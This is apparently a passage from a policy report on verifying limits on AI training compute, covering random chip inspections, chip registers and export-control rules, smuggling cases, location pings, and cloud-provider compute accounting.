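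Using fewer chips for longer hardly helps a developer evade the checks. If inspectors make 300 checks a month, they have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a one-month run on 1 per cent of the chips. If the developer instead uses 0.1 per cent of the chips for ten months, inspectors make 3,000 checks during the run, and the chance is still 95 per cent. Shavit found that even a run 100 times as long reduced the probability of detection by less than 5 per cent. Using more chips for less time doesn't help either, because the same number of copies ends up on more chips.

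A verifier using random checks can detect smaller violations by hiring more inspectors. This is an advantage over accounting for total use, where extra staff can't remove a bias in the estimate of utilisation.

### What the random checks depend on

The calculation assumes that the inspector has a complete list of chips. However many checks the inspector makes, they will never select a chip that isn't on the list. Shavit points out that manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips by 2023, many without the necessary security features, and that governments might be unable to upgrade or even locate them. A thousand unlisted H100s at 40 per cent utilisation could perform 10^25 operations in about 290 days, and eighty could perform 10^24 in a year.

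This calculation also assumes that the checks are independent. H100s usually come eight to a server, and a training run normally uses the whole server. An inspector who checks all eight chips in each of 38 servers has made just over 300 checks but has only 38 independent samples. If the run occupies 1 per cent of the servers, the probability of finding it is about 32 per cent, instead of the 95 per cent that 300 independent checks would give. The inspector should therefore count servers rather than chips, or check one chip in each of 300 servers.

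The number of checks needed also depends on how reliable each check is. If a check exposes a participating chip only half the time, the inspector needs 600 checks instead of 300. If the owner has found a way to disable the logging invisibly on every chip, no number of checks is enough. Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its security features, so the scheme relies on the attack leaving physical damage that an inspector would notice. A chip maker that colluded with its own government could avoid leaving such damage by building in a hidden way to switch off the logging.

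The most serious gap may be in deciding which chips must keep logs. Owners also use AI chips for work such as climate modelling, and Shavit had no straightforward way to distinguish that work from training. Until someone finds one, owners would have to exempt some chips, and the guarantee would cover only the chips they had agreed to include. If an owner exempted 5 per cent of a fleet of 100,000, those 5,000 chips could perform 10^25 operations in about two months.

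Several owners could also contribute a few chips each to one forbidden run. An inspector who audits only one owner would then be looking for a much smaller share of chips. Shavit proposes treating all the owners' chips as one fleet, which takes more checks and is probably practical only for the largest runs.

### Why proposals focus on thousands of chips

Baker and colleagues limit their verification scheme to uses of thousands of high-end chips over several months, partly because many verification methods depend on sampling and approximation, which make it hard to distinguish a small violation from statistical noise. Checking smaller uses would also mean intruding on less powerful clusters and even consumer hardware. They also think the largest-scale development and deployment carry unique risks and are therefore the most important to verify.

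The limit is not given in operations, but at 40 per cent utilisation, 2,000 H100s running for two months perform about 4 × 10^24 operations, and 9,000 running for six months perform about 6 × 10^25. The EU's threshold is within that range and California's is above it. The MIRI draft's ban at 10^24 and its limit of 16 unmonitored chips are both below the range. Baker and colleagues suggest that verification may be practical only for much larger uses, involving hundreds of thousands of chips. Running 100,000 H100s for three months would perform about 3 × 10^26 operations.

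They deliberately avoid tying the definition to a particular chip, because consumer hardware may eventually match today's industrial computing power. The number of operations within their scope therefore grows with each chip generation. With B200s at the same utilisation, the range above would be about 9 × 10^24 to 1.3 × 10^26 operations. A treaty threshold fixed in operations could start inside the range that inspectors can handle and later fall below it.

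Baker and colleagues assume that a cheating developer would choose the weakest part of the verification system, so reducing the error in one part may achieve little. They also warn that small violations in different places can add up. A developer could hide 5 × 10^24 operations in the accounting error at a declared site and perform another 5 × 10^24 on about 400 unlisted H100s over a year. If the developer could combine the two into one training run, the run would total 10^25 operations. The verifier should therefore add the possible errors at declared sites to an allowance for missing chips before claiming that it can detect a run of a given size.

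### How much uncertainty governments accept

These calculations don't determine what probability of detection a government should demand. For a run on 1 per cent of the chips, 69 checks give a 50 per cent chance of detection, 230 give 90 per cent, and 459 give 99 per cent. A 50 per cent risk of exposure might be enough to deter a state that would lose a lot if caught. The IAEA expects stronger detection to deter more, but says the level of deterrence is essentially impossible to quantify.

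In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the ban would have needed on-site inspections. Nikita Khrushchev proposed three a year, while Washington wanted seven. An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, a US national-security publication, argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. More inspections would have given more assurance, but also more opportunities for espionage. The two sides had other disagreements too, and the treaty they signed later that year didn't cover underground tests.

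A rough calculation supports the article's reading. If 50 tremors a year had remained ambiguous and one had been a test, three random inspections would have had a 6 per cent chance of finding it, and seven would have had a 14 per cent chance. Inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but there is no technical reason why a ban would become acceptable with seven inspections but not with three.

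The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 set a limit of 150 kilotons, although seismologists could detect much smaller explosions. Weapon designers couldn't predict the size of a test exactly, so the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, though either side could ask for consultations. This meant that a single high reading was not automatically a violation, but it didn't prevent later accusations of Soviet cheating.

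Governments can tolerate more uncertainty under some agreements than others. The War on the Rocks article considers one in which the United States and China would tell each other about large training runs in advance, without limiting what either could train. If the runs that worry them exceed 10^26 operations, they might not mind missing one of 2 × 10^25. But under the MIRI draft, the same run would be 20 times the legal limit.

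The article's main argument is that solving one verification problem can make another worse. Restricting inspectors' access protects secrets but leaves more uncertainty, which opponents of the agreement can use to demand more access. Better AI analysis makes this tradeoff harder, because tools that detect a forbidden run can also extract secrets from data that looked harmless. A series of compute totals might reveal the timing of a company's experiments, and a record of faulty chips might show how reliable a country's computing capacity is. States would also have to consider what a rival could learn from stored data with future tools.

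Monthly accounts would let an inspector detect a smaller quick violation than annual accounts would, but they would also reveal roughly when a company began a large run. The article proposes letting the inspected party verify what the monitoring equipment collected, kept and disclosed, but acknowledges that nobody knows whether this would work against a determined state.

In Shavit's scheme, the inspector sees fingerprints of a model's parameters instead of the parameters themselves, so more checks do not necessarily reveal more about the model. They do still reveal where the chips are and perhaps which chips worked together. Random checks are therefore a better way to lower the detection limit than increasingly detailed accounts, provided that the logging can be made trustworthy.

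Negotiators could also copy the 1974 arrangement and write the tolerance into the agreement. The text would specify the false-alarm rate, the probability of detecting a run of a given size, and the amount of unexplained compute that entitles the other side to inspect further. An unexplained 6 × 10^25 operations at a large site would then lead to extra chip checks within a fixed number of days. It would count as a violation only if the operator refused the checks or they found a forbidden run.

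## Counting chips from factory through export to data centre

Random checks work only if the verifier has a nearly complete list of AI chips, and no public list is close to complete. Companies keep records at every stage of a chip's life, but they count different things at each stage, and each new owner starts a separate set.

### From wafer to scrap

| Stage | Main records | Unit | Who holds them |
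|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Wafer orders, yield data | Wafers and working dies | The foundry, such as TSMC |
| Packaging and testing | Test results, delivery notes | Finished chips | The packaging company and the chip's designer |
| Server assembly and sale | Purchase orders, invoices | Chips or servers, and money | The designer, server builder or distributor |
| Export | Licence if required, export filing, end-use statement | Chips or servers, and their value | The exporter and the US government |
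| Transport | Air waybill or bill of lading, tracking data | Packages | The carrier, exporter and buyer |
| Installation | Intake log, rack inventory | Serial numbers | The data-centre operator |
| Resale | Invoice | Chips or servers, and money | The buyer and seller |
| Retirement | Often none that an outsider could check | None | The last owner |

A foundry makes dies, the bare pieces of silicon inside a chip, on round wafers. A standard wafer has room for about 60 dies the size of an H100's, but some will have defects. Ten thousand wafers would yield 360,000 working dies if 60 per cent were good and 480,000 if 80 per cent were. A verifier who knew only the number of wafers could therefore be wrong by more than 100,000 chips. The verifier would do better to count after packaging, when a company has joined the die to its memory and tested the finished chip.

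The foundry also needs to know who the chips are really for. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights found a TSMC die in one of Huawei's Ascend AI chips, although US rules had cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, later issued *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Under the rule, an advanced logic chip is presumed to be a restricted AI chip unless there is evidence to the contrary. An approved packaging company can supply that evidence by, for example, attesting that the chip has too few transistors. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a further rule in November 2026 left fewer ways to overcome the presumption, depending on where the chip's designer has its headquarters.

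Chips become harder to follow once they are on sale. As Avellar and Grunewald (2026) explain in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, some customers buy directly from Nvidia, some from server builders such as Dell or Super Micro, and others through resellers. There are only a few major distributors but many small resellers around the world. Nvidia and the server builders aren't liable for what a reseller does with the chips unless they know it intends to divert them, though they can't deliberately ignore warning signs.

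Before a shipment leaves the United States, the exporter or its freight forwarder files the details electronically. BIS, the Census Bureau and customs officers can see these filings, but the public can't. An auditor with access could sample chips at random and compare the licence with the invoice, the waybill and the buyer's intake log. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method's effectiveness as low because people can forge documents or hide behind obscure company structures, and they think following every chip through every resale would be infeasible.

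Even accurate export filings show only how many chips have gone to a customer, who may since have sold or discarded some. General US record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs. One trusted-customer programme did require data centres to keep them and report twice a year, but Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists it among the programmes that the November 2026 rule abolished. Other governments may fill part of the gap. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use.

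Chip retirement is the easiest stage to neglect. Under a cap, an owner could report working chips as scrap and move them to a hidden site. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that officials verify the disposal of every AI chip declared broken or obsolete, much as they would for chemical or nuclear materials. It would also require sellers of high-end chips to obtain a licence that identifies the chips, the recipient and any planned transfers.

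### How US export rules use TPP

US export rules measure chips by total processing performance (TPP), which combines a chip's speed with the bit length of the numbers it processes. The rules use TPP both to decide which chips need a licence and to add up large quantities of chips.

Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) gives the limit for a single chip as a TPP of 4,800. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more is also over the limit if it has at least 5.92 TPP per square millimetre of silicon. This second limit stops manufacturers from getting around the first by selling several small, dense chips instead of one large one. Nvidia's H20 has a TPP of about 2,370 and a density of about 2.9, so it was under both limits despite its fast memory. The US government imposed a licence requirement on it anyway in April 2025.

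The "diffusion rule" of January 2025 would have used TPP to cap chip imports by country. Outside the closest US allies, a country could have imported the equivalent of 50,000 advanced GPUs, or 100,000 if its government signed an agreement with Washington, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Fifty thousand H100s have a combined TPP of about 790 million. BIS planned to count export licences against each country's allocation from 1 January 2025 and publish the running totals.

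These totals would not have shown how many chips a country had. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains that approved companies would have had separate allocations that did not count towards the country's allocation. Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) says that one kind of approval would have let a company buy the equivalent of up to 320,000 GPUs over two years, more than six times the basic country cap.

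The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the diffusion rule, which no administration had ever enforced. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally removed it on 19 November 2026. The new rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion. Chips for US-headquartered companies there are exempt but subject to monthly reporting, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule also restricts large-scale remote access for Chinese companies, with a threshold of 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s.

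The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relaxed its policy on sales to China in January 2026. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider applications case by case, instead of presuming refusal, if a chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 is within both limits, and AMD's MI325X is only just within them. An independent US laboratory must confirm each shipment's specifications before export, though it can do so by testing a sample.

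For each product, the rule caps the total TPP exported to China and Macau at 50 per cent of the total TPP shipped to customers for use in the United States since the product's launch. If US customers had received a million H200s, Nvidia could apply to send up to 500,000 to China. But the cap rises with every US sale and applies to each product separately, so it doesn't set a maximum for China's total compute.

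### Why licence data can't give a total for China

A licence permits a sale but doesn't show that one took place. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia had stopped selling H200s under licence by its November 2026 earnings call, yet it had earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the previous quarter. Licence data would also miss smuggled chips, chips that China imported before the controls, and chips that Huawei and other Chinese companies design.

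No good measurement of chip smuggling exists. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that diversion to China is indisputable but its exact volume is unknown. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

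*5G CATS* (2026), a paper that proposes tracking chips through mobile networks, cites a report that Nvidia GPUs worth about $1 billion reached restricted destinations in the three months to July 2025. At $40,000 each, that would be 25,000 H100s, or fewer chips if they were newer models or the smugglers charged a premium. Working together at 40 per cent utilisation, 25,000 H100s could perform 10^25 operations in 12 days.

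Prosecutions reveal more about how chips are diverted than about how many. The cases below are allegations. In August 2025, prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two Chinese nationals with sending controlled Nvidia GPUs to China through freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia for nearly three years. In March 2026, three men with links to Super Micro, including a co-founder of the company, were also charged. In October, police arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business, over more than $300 million of servers that allegedly went through the same two countries with false paperwork. *5G CATS* notes that investigators reconstructed these diversions from shipping and payment records months or years later. The prosecutors' totals are in dollars and cover only the schemes that were detected.

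*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) criticises the export controls more broadly for assuming that officials can check who uses a chip and detect its diversion through third countries, without providing the means to do so. A treaty that relied on US export data would have the same weakness, and China would have no reason to accept the data as complete.

### Checking where chips are

The obvious check is to visit the buyer and count the chips. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the alleged smugglers in the Super Micro case had already sent the real servers to China, so they prepared for inspection by setting out non-working replicas with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant posed as an assistant from the local law firm. Besides counting the equipment, inspectors would have to test that it works and check its labels for tampering. Another option is to choose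 chips at random and ask the owner to send them back at short notice, but this is hard when the chips are in another country.

Location verification works by timing a chip's reply to a server at a known place, called a landmark. The server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore and could not answer a landmark there in less than 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster.

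This measurement can distinguish Singapore from Shenzhen, but not northern Vietnam from the Chinese province across the border. It also depends on the secret key staying in the chip. MIRI's *Summary*, an informal version of Scher and Thiergart's report, warns that current chips aren't designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting the key. An attacker with the key could answer from a computer at the declared site while the chip worked elsewhere. A chip switched off in a warehouse doesn't answer, so it looks the same as one a smuggler has disconnected.

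CSET still considers pings the best option when combined with physical inspections, and says the cost would be feasible but not trivial. It expects them to generate leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive. It also thinks advocates have paid too little attention to the shortcomings of pings. Leads are valuable for export enforcement, but a treaty verifier would need more, since the attacker might be the government that controls both the site and the chip maker.

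The US Congress may soon require some form of checking. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee 42–0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. Eastland reports that in early December congressional leaders agreed to include the Act in the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The Act was not yet law at that point.

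The act would not necessarily require pings. A July 2025 U.S. House draft, *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), also allowed on-site audits or, for US companies that kept secure control of their chips, a certificate that all of them were accounted for. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal background, fairly objects that the March version calls for "periodic" rather than random audits, which could give an owner time to move chips beforehand. That version would also give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement.

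In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements untested and potentially infeasible. But Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not comment, but it has since said it will require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to run software that can track its processors for US government audits.

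A ping system for a treaty would need an operator that both sides accept. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS operate the landmark servers, which makes sense for US exports but would be unacceptable to Beijing. Huawei's chips would also need an equivalent mechanism that American engineers could examine. The system would reveal to its operator where each country keeps its computing capacity.

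### An international register

Scher and Thiergart argue for tracking chips rather than data centres mainly because the chip supply chain is narrow. MIRI adds that many data centres don't train AI, so a list of buildings would include many irrelevant ones. Visiting inspectors would count the chips, check them for tampering and review the site's security. These inspections would require an intrusive agreement but almost no new technology. Remote location checks would reduce the need for site access once chips were secure enough.

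The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require chips to be monitored from the point of production. They consider this quite feasible because Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, though they acknowledge that China's own supply chain is growing. They are stricter about chip-making equipment than about chips, because a chip usually lasts only a few years while a factory can keep producing more. If monitoring proved impossible, they suggest banning the production of new AI chips. Inspectors would then only have to confirm that factories had closed or were making something else, but the world would lose the benefits of those chips.

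Plan A, a 2026 proposal for the United States and China to regulate AI together, includes a more detailed registration scheme, which Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes and defends. Chip factories, the companies that buy the chips, and the data centres that house them would register with the government and accept inspections. Owners would need permission to resell their chips. Data centres that train AI would have to publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and be able to prove what code they were running. Eventually, software would let either the United States or China halt the chips at any time.

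Several critics called this an Orwellian dystopia or a "global panopticon". Astral Codex Ten replies that the United States already regulates addictive medicines such as Xanax in much the same way, through registered factories, inspected pharmacies and a database of sales. This annoys doctors and patients but hasn't created a surveillance state. AI chips should be easier to regulate because they come from fewer factories and cost too much to be in anyone's laptop. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on consumer devices would require 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers, which would be impossible to do secretly. If production of consumer devices looked likely to double, governments might have to limit it or redesign the chips.

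The pharmacy comparison convincingly answers fears about ordinary people's privacy, but it deals less well with the concerns of companies and governments. A pharmacy's records aren't open to a rival state, and no foreign government can switch the pharmacy off. Registration has also never stopped people from diverting medicines. Some diversion may be tolerable in drug policy, but a treaty can fail if the missing chips all end up in the same place. Astral Codex Ten describes the deal as "trustless", meaning that neither side could cheat even if it wanted to. That would be true only if the register included every factory and inspectors could also establish how many chips existed before the register began.

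### A balance for one country

The nuclear inspectors' balance can be adapted to a country's chips. The verifier calculates how many the country should have:

Expected stock = opening stock + imports + domestic output − retirements

Subtracting the declared stock leaves the unexplained chips. The following invented example gives all quantities in H100-equivalents and assumes that inspectors have confirmed every chip the country declared and that there are no exports.

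| Entry | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 1,000,000 | 200,000 |
| Recorded imports | 300,000 | 10,000 |
| Smuggled imports | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| Domestic output | 300,000 | 40,000 |
| Retirements | −100,000 | 30,000 |
| Expected stock | 1,600,000 | 212,000 |
| Declared stock | 1,450,000 | 0 |
| Unexplained | 150,000 | 212,000 |

If the errors are independent, the total standard error is the square root of the sum of their squares, which is 212,000 chips. The 150,000 unexplained chips are less than one standard error, so they may not exist. If they do exist, they could perform 10^25 operations in about two days at 40 per cent utilisation.

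With the nuclear inspectors' multiplier of 3.29, the smallest hidden stock the verifier would reliably detect is about 700,000 chips. Perfect records of the year's imports, output and retirements would lower this threshold only to about 660,000. Halving the error in the opening stock would lower it to about 400,000. Better customs data would improve detection only slightly in the first year, because almost all the uncertainty is about chips the country already had.

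The error in the opening stock may be larger than 20 per cent for China. China stopped submitting machines to the Top500, a public ranking of supercomputers, in 2022. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* compared its database with an outside estimate of China's total AI computing power and found that the database covered 10 to 20 per cent of it. A verifier who knew of 100,000 chips and applied that range would estimate a total of between 500,000 and a million.

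The balance can suggest that chips are missing but not where they are, so the verifier would also have to search for undeclared data centres. With cooling and other equipment, 10,000 H100s draw about 14 megawatts, which is hard to conceal from the electricity company. A thousand draw about 1.4 megawatts, which an ordinary factory might use, and Scher and colleagues were unsure whether such small sites would be easy to find. A government could spread the 150,000 missing chips over 150 sites of that size, though it would have to connect them for a single large training run. According to Astral Codex Ten, the largest successful decentralised run so far reached only about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale. Each extra site would also need staff who could reveal it, and a verifier who found one site could use its suppliers and network links to look for the others.

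Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem in South Africa, which joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 after years of secretly enriching uranium. To check the country's first declaration, the IAEA went through the old operating records of its enrichment plants. Chip inspectors could ask foundries, packagers and server builders for their past production records. These would be more complete if governments required companies to start preserving them now.

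The error from the opening stock would also shrink over time, as old chips fail or become too expensive to run. If chips last about five years, nearly all those in use five years after the register began would have come from monitored factories. But the yearly errors would add up over the same period. In the example, the errors other than the opening stock are about 71,000 chips a year, or 160,000 after five years if they are independent. That is not much better than the original 200,000, and most of it comes from smuggling and domestic output.

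## Counting compute rented from cloud providers

A register of chips shows who owns each one, but many owners rent theirs out, so a company can train a large model without buying any. The cloud or compute provider, which rents out the chips, may be the only outsider with a record of how many the company used and for how long. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed using these records to check what AI developers tell regulators. The proposal is modelled on how banks identify their customers, record transactions and report suspicious ones.

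### What a provider can see

The table draws on interviews that Heim and colleagues held with commercial providers and on the providers' privacy policies.

| Information | Does the provider collect it? | Could a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, billing address, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Type and number of chips, hours rented | Yes, for billing | Hardly or not at all |
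| Power use, traffic between servers | Usually, for maintenance | Yes, but the work would probably run less efficiently |
| How busy each chip's circuits and memory are | Some providers do | Yes, but the work would probably run less efficiently |
| Code, training data, model settings | No | Only if the provider relied on the customer's own account |

Providers therefore have strong evidence of how much hardware is rented but weak evidence of who is using it. They can investigate their largest customers more thoroughly, as banks do with risky clients, for example by commissioning a report on who ultimately owns a customer's company.

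Some customers rent "bare metal" servers, on which they install all the software themselves. The provider then has less access to readings from inside the server, but it still controls the network and can meter the power.

A provider normally can't see what model a customer is training, on what data, or why. Providers promise not to look at customers' code and data except as needed to keep the system running or comply with the law. Confidential computing might eventually let a customer prove a single fact, such as which dataset it used, but as of 2024 nobody had fully tested this for training runs.

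### From a rental bill to a number of operations

Heim and colleagues call their method compute accounting. It starts from the rental bill and applies the chip-hour method without utilisation:

Upper bound = chips × seconds × peak operations per second

Multiplying by an assumed utilisation gives a more realistic estimate.

The provider can then replace the assumption with measurements. Counters inside each chip record how many instructions it has carried out. Memory traffic is a less direct measure of the work done, and power readings also help, although power doesn't rise in proportion to that work. Even a perfect count gives only the maximum size of any one training run, because the customer may have split the hours among several jobs.

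The upper bound also depends on the number format, which the rental bill doesn't show. A provider that assumed 16-bit arithmetic would set the bound too low only if the customer used 8-bit arithmetic and achieved more than half of the 8-bit peak. Nvidia's own benchmark of Llama 3.1 405B did not exceed half.

Providers also need to use the same peak-performance rating for each type of chip. Heim and colleagues calculate that 10^26 operations would take about 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34 per cent utilisation. That implies a peak of roughly 630 trillion operations per second per chip. With the H100's dense 16-bit rating instead, the same calculation gives about 38,000 chips.

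### Telling training from inference

If a law or treaty limits only training, the provider also has to work out what the customer used the chips for. The simplest clue is the order, since few customers need tens of thousands of chips with fast connections between them. During pre-training, the chips are busy at a fairly constant rate and servers exchange data in regular patterns. Little traffic goes to the outside world, whereas inference for a public service has to send answers to its users.

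Heim and colleagues suggest that providers first list which of their clusters could train a frontier model, then record what known workloads look like on those clusters. Customers renting these clusters would declare their intended use. Software would compare each declaration with the measurements, and staff would investigate doubtful cases.

The early evidence for such software is encouraging but limited. Classifiers trained on a public dataset of more than 3,000 workloads were 95 per cent accurate at telling ten AI model designs apart. But researchers had mostly run the workloads themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, and telling designs apart is a different task from distinguishing training from inference. A 5 per cent error rate could also be too high in practice. Suppose a provider handles 1,000 large workloads a year, of which 10 are training runs it must report. A classifier with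 95 per cent accuracy would probably catch nine or ten of them, but it would also flag about 50 workloads that the provider didn't need to report.

Reinforcement learning makes the task harder because a classifier might label the hours spent generating trial answers as inference. These answers usually stay inside the cluster, which would help to distinguish them from answers sent to users, but a customer could send out fake traffic. Heim and colleagues expect such disguises to waste computing time, perhaps enough to deter a company already spending tens of millions of dollars on a run. A government that badly wanted the model might accept the extra cost.

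### One customer, three providers

Suppose a company rents 20,000 H100s for 60 days from each of three providers, in a country whose law requires developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations.

| | Each provider | All three |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 28.8 million | 86.4 million |
| Upper bound at the 16-bit peak | 1.0 × 10^26 | 3.1 × 10^26 |
| Estimate at 40 per cent utilisation | 4.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 |

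Each provider's estimate is well below the threshold, so none has a reason to report the customer. The three estimates together exceed it, but someone would have to add up the accounts to see this. Each provider's upper bound is a slightly better warning, since it is just above 10^26 before rounding, but the customer could bring it below that by renting for 58 days instead of 60.

Even the combined total doesn't prove a violation. The company may have trained three separate models using 4.1 × 10^25 operations each, which would be legal. If it trained one model at all three sites at once, the sites would have to exchange data throughout, and this should appear in the providers' network records. The company could instead use the sites one after another and move the partly trained model between them. A model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would require copying roughly 6 terabytes, including the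 extra values that the training software keeps for each parameter. At 100 gigabits per second, each copy would take about eight minutes. The run would last six months instead of two, but would leave much less evidence that the three rentals were connected.

Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record the rate of computation as well as the total. At 40 per cent utilisation, 20,000 H100s reach 10^26 operations in about five months. If the law required providers to report any customer whose chips could reach the threshold within six months, all three providers would have to report the company. But that rule would set the limit at about 16,000 H100s per provider, and the company could avoid being reported by renting 15,000 from each of four providers.

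They also argue that a well-chosen threshold discourages splitting. If the threshold is just above today's models and the next generation needs ten times as much compute, a developer would need more than ten providers to keep each share below it, and few providers have that much capacity. This is a reasonable argument for a threshold of 10^26 operations if runs only slightly above it are not a major concern. It is much weaker for a ban at 10^24, as in the MIRI draft, because 2,000 H100s can perform 10^24 operations in about 15 days, and many more providers could supply that.

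Somebody therefore has to add up each customer's compute across providers. The customer could report its own total, but the providers' records are supposed to be a check on that report. Providers could share data with each other, but telling competitors about their customers may break antitrust law. It would probably be most practical for providers to report large customers to a public authority, starting well below the legal threshold. If they reported every customer with an upper bound of 10^25 or more, a developer at 40 per cent utilisation would need at least 25 providers to reach 10^26 unnoticed. The authority would also need a common way to identify customers, such as the 20-character legal entity identifier that banks already use.

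Under a treaty, the three providers might be in three countries. No national authority would then have all the records, so a joint body would have to add up the compute, and each government would have to trust that the others had handed over all their records.

### Resellers, subsidiaries and users abroad

A provider that rents chips to a reseller may know nothing about the reseller's customers, so a reseller with hundreds of small clients can look like one very large developer. A single developer can also look like several smaller ones if it rents through several resellers or if its subsidiaries each open an account.

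Renting also lets users in one country run chips located in another. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as the United States tightened its controls on China. Chinese companies couldn't buy the best chips, but apparently could legally rent them in neighbouring countries. Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli* relays a Wall Street Journal report that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Nvidia chips in Indonesia this way. The Indonesian operator reportedly bought the chips only after finding the Chinese customer. If each chip had the B200's TPP of 36,000, the cluster's total was about 83 million.

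That is about seven times the limit in the US rule of November 2026. Anyone supplying advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or certain other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that this includes access through an intermediary or for a subsidiary whose ultimate parent is in one of those countries. According to Katten, it also covers customers that train models for such a company. If a data centre won't identify its customers, the supplier has to resolve that warning sign before going ahead.

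The rule also applies to chips already in place, so a foreign data centre that starts renting them to a Chinese company needs authorisation if the rental exceeds the limit. Data centres that were already providing this service have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or posts, but Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) notes that the exemption doesn't extend to systems with generative models.

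For a treaty, the rule's treatment of ownership and intermediaries is more useful than its threshold. The threshold limits capacity, not total computation, so a customer just below it could still perform about 9 × 10^24 operations in a year at 40 per cent utilisation. The rule combines capacity only within one data centre or across facilities that Morrison Foerster describes as networked to work "as a unified whole". A company that rented 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected sites might therefore stay within the limit, and could move a model from one site to the next.

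A treaty also has to settle which country rented computation counts toward. If a Chinese company's Singaporean subsidiary rents chips in Malaysia from an American provider, it could count toward any of the four countries. One workable rule is to count the chips where they are located and the computation where the customer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters. Malaysia would then declare the hardware, China would declare the training run, and the provider's records would link the two declarations.

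### Laws on identifying cloud customers

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer and report those who trained very large models. An advisory committee on telecommunications had already criticised checks on all foreign customers as ineffective against cyber threats, bad for privacy and harmful to US competitiveness. Heim and colleagues propose identifying only customers with frontier-scale use, including American ones, since a dangerous model could just as well come from a domestic developer. They take no position on the broader checks.

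In January 2025, before the department had finalised the rule, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the basis for the rule's reporting requirement. The identity checks were also based on a 2021 order, so the revocation did not automatically end the proposal, but its status since then is unclear.

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit power to control remote use of restricted chips. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips* reported on 17 November that the Senate had not yet passed it. The bill will lapse if it hasn't become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

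BIS issued its November rule without waiting for the Act, which leaves the rule open to challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to export controls, and had supported the Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. BIS now claims that its rules have prohibited large rentals to Chinese companies since 2023.

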